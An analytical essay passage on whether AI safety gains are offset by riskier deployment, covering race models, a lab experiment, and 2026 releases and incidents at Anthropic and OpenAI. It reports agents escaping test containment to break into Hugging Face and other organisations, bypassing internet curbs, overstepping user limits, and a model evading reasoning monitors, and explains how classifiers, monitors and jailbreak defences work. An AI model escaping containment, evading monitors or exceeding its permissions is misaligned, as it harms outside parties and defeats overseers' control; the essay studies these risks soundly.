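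In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied the same effect between two rival states. In each round, a state can wait, use a weaker version of a technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The model sets the harm to each state from a disaster at 1 and the harm from losing the contest between 0 and 1. The second number measures the enmity between the states.

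With enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, neither state uses the powerful version if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time. If scientists make it slightly safer, so that the chance falls below 20%, both states use it once the one behind has caught up, and the overall risk of disaster jumps. The overall risk jumps again when the chance falls below about 17%, because both states then use it at every stage. Further safety work after that lowers the overall risk without causing another jump.

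When enmity between the states is higher, they will accept a more dangerous technology, so safety work starts to help sooner. This resembles the case of careless companies at the limit of performance. Enmity still isn't desirable, because reducing it never raises the overall risk in the model and often lowers it. The results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work on powerful weapons until it is good enough to cut the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. That advice is hard to follow because a researcher would need to know how close a government is to deploying the weapon, and waiting does harm if the government deploys it anyway. The jumps in risk are also large partly because each state is given only a few versions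 to choose from. With many versions in between, risk would rise more gradually.

### How much of the gain might AI companies give back?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) builds a numerical model of a race between three AI companies. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. Finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning the commercial prize against that rival by 2.5. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any company wipes out what all three stand to gain.

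At full speed, each company spends half its computing power on capability research, the race lasts 18 months, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Gan then asked what would happen if safety research became more productive.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if nobody sped up | Computing power spent on capability | Actual risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as assumed | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
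| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The companies speed up in every case, but they keep most of the safety gain. In the last row they cannot move any more computing power out of safety research, because the model reserves 5% for it, and the offset falls again.

The offset is probably lower than in the two-company example because extra computing power adds little speed. A company that cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to 25% finishes in 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. In that sense, the benefit of going faster levels off, as it does for a driver.

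Less productive safety research can also speed up the race. When Gan cut its productivity by a quarter, the companies moved to the 95% limit and the risk rose to 89%. A company slows down only if it learns something useful about safety by waiting, so it has less reason to wait when it learns less.

The safety gains look small next to the effect of a common limit on speed. If all three companies had to use the same research share and chose it to maximise their joint value, they would stretch the race to 69 months and the risk would be 6%. If they could delay the finish by no more than a year, the risk would be 47%. If only one company slowed to the joint pace, the other two would cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk would fall to 57%. That drop is just over a quarter of the reduction from the common limit.

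Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reached similar conclusions in another 2026 model, summarised by UChicago Harris (2026). In their model, each company devotes a larger share of its resources to speed when there are more companies. If one company can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. Companies may also keep racing when they expect the outcome to be bad on balance, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

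Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed. If audits made each company spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The same safety spending under a common speed limit would reduce the risk to 4%. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

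All these figures depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to use half their computing power for capability. If the race takes less than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that choice. The offset of a quarter to a third therefore illustrates what the assumptions imply, though it does show that a race between companies need not cancel a safety gain completely.

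### Cheaper computing power

Companies could also become safer by getting more resources, since they could then afford more safety work without falling behind. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when this happens. In their model, companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A company's performance *p* and its safety *S*, meaning its odds of avoiding a disaster, are

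p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

S = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. If a company doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds improve by about 19% when θ = 0.5 and worsen by about 16% when θ = 1.5.

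Cheaper computing power therefore lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller. If α and β are equal, the threshold is 1. Estimating θ for real AI systems would largely settle which case applies, but there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

Subsidies for one company can also raise total risk. Jensen and colleagues called a company safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. In their calculations, subsidising a company much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually made the race safer, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more safety-conscious often made it more dangerous. A very large subsidy to a single company could make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals could no longer compete and it could spend freely on safety. This result assumes that the company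 wants only to win. If it also valued building powerful systems sooner, it might spend the subsidy on performance.

### A safety rule that makes products less safe

The party that uses up a safety gain may not be the one the measure applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. Both can make the product safer, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either.

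A simple example uses their type of cost function. Suppose each of two companies earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and pays the square of the safety it adds. Without any rule, each adds 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn. The product then has a safety of 1.0, and each company makes 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.8, below its current 1.0. The rule lowers the product's safety to 0.8, because the developer can now add nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist would have stopped at 0.5 on its own, but it will comply because it still makes a profit of 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. The developer earns 0.8 and spends nothing, which is better than the 0.75 it would make without the rule.

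The result is different if the regulator sets a minimum for both companies, say 0.55 for the developer and 1.1 for the final product. Each company then adds 0.55 and earns 1.1 − 0.30 = 0.80. The product is safer than it was without any rule, and both companies earn more. Each would have been willing to do a little more if it could be sure the other would too, and the rules provide that assurance.

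Laufer and colleagues found that this backfiring is common in their model. It occurs wherever, without a rule, the developer would have spent something on safety and the specialist would have made a profit. The model leaves out other reasons developers might care about safety, such as their reputation or the risk of lawsuits, which would make them less willing to stop their own safety work entirely.

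### What people did in a laboratory race

All of these models assume that companies calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) recorded what people chose in a similar position. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so the average length was nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had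 chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules put a cautious player at a disadvantage, because one Unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

The researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices either. The experiment therefore found no detectable sign that people would offset a cut in the maximum risk from 90% to 60% by choosing Unsafe more often. If people play as before after such a cut, they keep the whole safety gain. The difference was bigger with a 10% group, which the researchers added later. Players in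 that group tended to choose Unsafe more often, but from the second round onwards the gap was not significant once the analysis allowed for what had happened earlier in the race.

The rival's behavior mattered more. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to keep choosing it.

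The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

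In this game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, but in the models, safety gains are most dangerous when the harm falls on others. Every participant also faced a rival, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have been more careful alone.

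## Have AI safety techniques already allowed riskier deployments?

Race models and laboratory games show what companies might do with a safety gain, but the best evidence of what AI companies have done is their own announcements, which became unusually explicit in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept a powerful model from the public in April and released a model of the same class in June, once it judged its safeguards strong enough. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did something similar with a model called Astra in August and September.

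Nobody has measured how much of the safety benefit of these or any other AI safeguards has been offset by riskier deployment, and no AI company has published anything comparable to the Munich taxi experiment. The companies' documents can show that a safeguard permitted a release, but not whether the release raised risk, because that depends on what would have happened without the release. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies, which profit from the releases.

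### Training on human feedback

The oldest example is the method that turned language models into chatbots. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, predicted text well but was often a poor assistant. It might answer a question with more questions, and it sometimes invented facts or produced insults. OpenAI's researchers saw this as a safety problem because the model was not doing what its users wanted.

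Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues described their remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

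1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A is one point ahead, it is 73%. Finally, the language model answered many more requests. The training algorithm reinforced whatever raised the score and penalized the model for moving too far from the version that imitated people.

The researchers called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often when it had to work from a supplied text, and it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful. But it also followed harmful instructions. When told to produce toxic text, it gave more toxic answers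 than GPT-3 did.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way. UBS analysts estimated that two months later it had 100 million monthly users. A method for making a model do what people want had helped to create a popular product, and the operating level rose enormously.

How much credit reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deserves is disputed. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that it had so far added little to the commercial value of language models. He wrote that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have come up with something similar to RLHF anyway. If he is right, chatbots would have spread without this safety research, perhaps a little later. Either way, OpenAI did not present human feedback as a requirement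 for release, so the case shows that a safety technique made a product more useful, but not that it allowed the release. Nobody has compared the harm from chatbots with the harm that less obedient ones would have caused.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 fit the question much better. In April it finished Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available, citing the large jump in its capabilities. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. Anthropic hoped to offer similar models to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

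On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, every other AI developer had "yet to develop". One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". The two statements are hard to reconcile. The charitable reading is that the safeguards were nearly finished on 2 June and Anthropic did not want to announce them before the last tests, but the announcements don't explain what changed that week.

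Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only approved organisations can use Mythos 5. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check the conversation for signs of cyberattacks, for biology and chemistry that could help someone make weapons, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects any of these, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, the public got practically the same performance as Mythos 5 users, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

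Anthropic's evidence for the safeguards mostly concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests to get past safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them first.

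Suppose that 200 approved organisations using the unrestricted model make one attempt at serious misuse a year between them, and that the public makes 300 attempts on the restricted one. If the safeguards stop 99% of the public attempts, three get through, so the wider release causes more misuse even though each attempt is far less likely to succeed. If they stop 99.9%, an average of 0.3 a year get through. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but a high blocking rate is little guide to total harm unless we also know the number of attempts.

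Releasing Fable 5 was almost certainly riskier than keeping the model inside Project Glasswing and much less risky than releasing it without safeguards. Holding it back might not have kept such abilities out of the wrong hands for long, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly with no safeguards. Wide access also helps defenders, and the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. These arguments may be right, but they are about whether the release was worth the risk rather than whether it was riskier.

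### Fable's safety margin

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

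Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was minor. Weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same flaws when the company repeated the work, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary coding. The government's controls were an operating cap imposed from outside, and it lifted them on 30 June, soon after the safeguard improved. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic doesn't say in its account how much the new classifier influenced the government's decision.

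Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin", and had made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that the public could use the model's other abilities. Because of the margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches something harmless. The margin also inconvenienced users, and Anthropic acknowledged that many had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

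Fable 5 launched with a crude classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this classifier let the company release the model while it worked on a better one, and that waiting would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". No other document from either company says so directly that a safeguard allowed an earlier deployment.

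By August Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and it diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The new version could distinguish harmless from dangerous requests more precisely, and Anthropic used that precision to allow more requests, much as a reactor owner with a better flow meter runs closer to the limit. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and ambiguous biology, but gave no figure for how often it missed them, so outsiders can't tell whether the update reduced safety. Fable still diverted professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

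In September Anthropic gave the public version of its new model a wider safety margin around cyber requests. The model was better at hacking than any the company had released before, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic also let everyone use the model to look for flaws in source code, which the original Fable's classifiers had restricted. False alarms were rarer than at Fable 5's launch.

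### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties deployment to safeguards. It sorts models by how much damage their abilities could do and requires stronger protection at each level. The highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical", covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its next model, Astra, and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

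Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and said that OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The public version, GPT-6 Astra, began to roll out on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse that kind of work, and added classifiers and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised.

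In a test with jailbreaks for harmful cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that got past this layer therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by about four-fifths. But Astra is also more capable at hacking. If a successful misuse of Astra did five times as much damage as a successful misuse of Sol, the improved refusals alone would leave the expected harm about the same. OpenAI has other layers of defence, and no one has measured how the damage from misusing the two models compares.

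The evidence on Astra's own conduct is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting shortcuts in the surrounding systems. With its usual safeguards off, Sol went after the shortcuts in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra was harder to monitor. It was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes could.

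OpenAI therefore improved one safeguard while another, the ability to read what the model is thinking, got weaker. There is clear evidence that safeguards allowed the release, because OpenAI's framework required them and the company delayed the model until it judged that requirement met. OpenAI sells both Astra and Sol, and its own tests don't settle whether Astra puts people at more risk.

### Letting coding agents work alone

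An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, as well as write. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for approval before every command or file change. This was safe in principle, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says it meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". It was also less safe than it looked, because people stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of them, and a later figure was 97%.

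Anthropic replaced the permission requests in two stages. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced sandboxing, which confines the agent to part of the computer and network so that it can act freely inside. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. In 2026 it added auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each risky action may go ahead. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

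In a first test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be 10 to 30%. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic admitted that for someone who reads every request carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

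Few people seem to read that carefully. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one plainly dangerous request. The testers did not know which part of their work the study was measuring.

| | Human approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 13.6% | 89% |
| Stopped after more than 50 earlier requests | about 5% | about the same as before |
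| Flagged real sessions with serious unintended harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The people missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. They were working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might have read more carefully if their own code had been at risk. But the gap is so large that they would very likely still have missed more than the classifier.

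The last row comes from real use in May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, based on how much harm the agent had done that the user hadn't asked for. Deleting records from a live database, for instance, counted as serious harm. The sessions with auto mode did better, but their users had chosen it, like the first buyers of antilock brakes, and may have differed in other ways. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flag sessions in which auto mode blocked something, many of those sessions will contain no harm, which makes auto mode's percentage look lower.

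Business customers who used auto mode also submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. These figures are the closest we have to what is needed to estimate an offset for any AI safeguard. If the fall from 6.3% to 2.4%, a drop of 62%, applied to all sessions and people did 25% more of everything, harm would fall by 52%, so the extra activity would offset about 15% of the safety gain. Activity would have to grow to 2.6 times its old level before total harm rose. But both assumptions are guesses. Anthropic compared flagged sessions rather than all of them, the people who adopted auto mode may have been more productive beforehand, and a longer unattended run gives an agent more chances to do damage.

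Users were giving agents more freedom before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened a little. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. New users let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Sandboxing arrived early in this period, but the longest runs grew gradually, and Anthropic suggests that the growth came from increasing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product.

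Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Whether that is safer depends on how fast an agent can do something irreversible. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

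Many users had already switched off the protection by hand. By June 2026, nearly half of active users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, usually one so broad that it allowed almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off. For these users, auto mode increases safety without increasing freedom. For the careful minority, it increases freedom and reduces safety, so the net effect depends on the size of each group. The evidence here points to lower risk per session overall, but total risk is unknown.

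Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code on 14 August. On 22 October it announced that it would do the same the following week in most of its Claude apps, whose users include many people who have never programmed. It still advises people to personally review changes to important live systems.

### Containment that failed

Developers test a model's most dangerous abilities to find out what it can do before anyone else does. They rely on containment, which means running the model on isolated computers that should keep it from reaching the outside world.

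In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

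OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, running the test without them made it more dangerous than ordinary use, a risk OpenAI accepted because it trusted the test's isolation. OpenAI had also not extended its monitoring to every test in which models could use tools. The attack harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's decision.

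Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. These incidents made Anthropic less certain, so by 1 September it had raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". Reuters reported a fourth incident later that month.

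These are the only cases here with recorded harm to outsiders. The developers ran models in a riskier way than they would have without a barrier, and the barrier was weaker than they thought. They made the same mistake as the operator who wrongly believed that her machine had become safer. The incidents don't prove that containment made matters worse overall, since companies might still have run some of the same tests without any isolation, and done more damage.

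### When safeguards fell short

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that, in response to the break-in, the company first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet on its research computers, then decided case by case what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

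The new rules required stronger isolation and much more monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should stop the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

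On 28 August, with the new requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large run. Astra went on sale the following week. This supports the idea that safety was limiting what OpenAI did, since the work stopped when the safeguards looked inadequate and restarted when the company thought they were good enough. In the race models, companies limited by safety are the most likely to turn a safety gain into performance. But there may be other explanations for the pause, which lasted only two weeks. OpenAI had just broken into another firm's systems, so it also had to think about lawsuits, customers and regulators.

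A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed restrictions on internet access, despite the measures taken in August. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

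Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within limits set by its users in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Unlike in the Fable 5 launch, the safeguards were not good enough to allow deployment. Shelving the model spares the public the risks of its use or misuse, but not every risk, since one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been released.

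If a training method kept GPT-6.1 Astra within its limits, the model would presumably be released. It would misbehave less often than the shelved version, but its safety should be compared with that of GPT-6 Astra, which users already have. Because the new model would be more capable, it could do more damage when it misbehaved, and people would trust it with more work. It would be safer than GPT-6 Astra only if a lower rate of misbehaviour outweighed both effects.

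## Do the historical cases apply to AI?

People who argue about AI often cite brakes but draw conflicting lessons from them. Some say better safeguards will let companies move faster and leave everyone better off. Others fear that safeguards will make dangerous releases acceptable, or think they help only if something also limits the pace. The older cases offer some support for each view, so the question is how closely AI resembles a train, an aircraft or a reactor.

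### Brakes make speed possible

Srinivasan (2026), a Harvard Business School professor, said in a February webinar that nobody builds a car to go 150 miles an hour without also building brakes for it. He added that companies were adopting AI faster than anyone could work out which brakes it needed.

The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer argues the point at more length in flyingpenguin's *No Brakes, No Speed*, a reply to a podcast that had presented him as wanting to slow AI down. In 1905 the Grover Shoe Factory in Massachusetts started an old spare boiler while engineers repaired its newer one. The old boiler exploded within hours and killed 58 workers. The state passed a boiler inspection law in 1907, engineers published a code in 1914, and states required boilers to meet it. Ottenheimer argues that steam power spread because owners, insurers and towns could now trust boilers they had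 not built.

He wants the same rule for AI agents, with no company allowed to run them until an independent inspector has certified their containment and monitoring. Customers who read about the 2026 break-ins now make their own checks before they use an agent, and a shared certificate would replace those separate checks with one. The journalist John Thornhill, in *Going faster will only slow AI down*, adds that a disaster could lead to a public backlash and excessive regulation.

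The boiler record supports part of this. In 1866 the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler began inspecting the boilers it covered, and Ottenheimer says those boilers failed far less often than others. But Hartford could refuse bad boilers, and careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. Steam also supplied most of the power in American factories by 1900, before the boiler laws existed. An industry that grows because people trust it can also have more accidents in total. Airlines grew enormously while total deaths fell, but regulators lowered the airlines' weather minimums only in steps.

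Insurers could impose similar limits on AI companies, but insurance can also encourage risk, because a company that expects its insurer to pay has less reason to avoid accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' checks outweigh that effect. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, monitor them, leave them to pay part of each loss or refuse to cover them. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks these checks could do a lot of good in AI, because developers race each other and may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. He doesn't expect the market to provide the cover by itself, so he recommends a law that makes the largest developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own jointly.

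### Safety research that makes a bad release acceptable

Writers on AI safety forums have worried for years that safety research can do harm. They point out that "capable" can mean either what a system is able to do or how well people can get it to do what they want. Safety research gives people more control over the system, which is often what a product lacks. A robot taxi that hit a pedestrian every week would have no market, so fixing that fault would also make the taxi a viable product.

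The people who decide on a release also bear only part of the possible harm, so they may accept more risk than the public would. Fixing small failures can make matters worse by removing the warnings that would have made people cautious about a more powerful system. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe formalized this worry in a model of rival states, where making a weapon slightly safer can lead both sides to use it.

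A short calculation shows when the worry is justified. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer releases it. A safety technique cuts the chance to 15% and persuades the developer to go ahead. If the developer would have released the system anyway, the technique has lowered the risk by five percentage points. Otherwise, it has raised the risk from zero to 15%. Let *p* be the chance that the developer would have gone ahead anyway. The risk without the technique is 20% × p, so the technique lowers the risk overall only if

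p > 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

A technique that cut the chance of catastrophe to 2% would lower the overall risk whenever *p* was above 10%. The most dangerous safety work therefore reassures people without reducing the risk much. A lot of research could fit that description if AI safety is all or nothing, meaning that a nearly safe system fails as badly as any other. The concern is much smaller if harm falls steadily as safety improves.

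The best reply is that *p* is usually high. Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos within a year, so holding one model back would have gained only limited time. Companies also do much of this research themselves because it helps sell their products, so an outside researcher who abstains may change little. Stopping a research programme is also easier than starting one, which is a reason to continue when its value is uncertain.

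Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has another reply, which he calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that rivals can adopt safety methods once a company publishes them, and that competition for staff makes companies copy each other's good practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the race models, a technique that every company adopts can also let them all go faster.

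Both sides can be right about different techniques. A researcher deciding what to publish would need to know *p* but usually has only a rough guess.

### Limiting the pace as well

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that safety work would fall behind unless companies also slowed down. Progress has sped up because AI systems now help to build their successors, and he had seen how badly such systems could go wrong when agents attacked Hugging Face. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to show the failures that worry him. Today's models do show them, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

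Two months later he proposed a US law with a "speed limit" that would bar a company from using a much more capable model to improve later models for 60 to 90 days after training it. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller-scale research continued.

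Some critics say this is far too little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would add about 190 days, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

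The waiting period works more like a reactor's delayed neutrons than like a control rod, which is what Amodei compared it to. Delayed neutrons give operators time to respond only while the prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction's growth alone. Gould and Bostock's result suggests that AI research can keep accelerating without the newest model.

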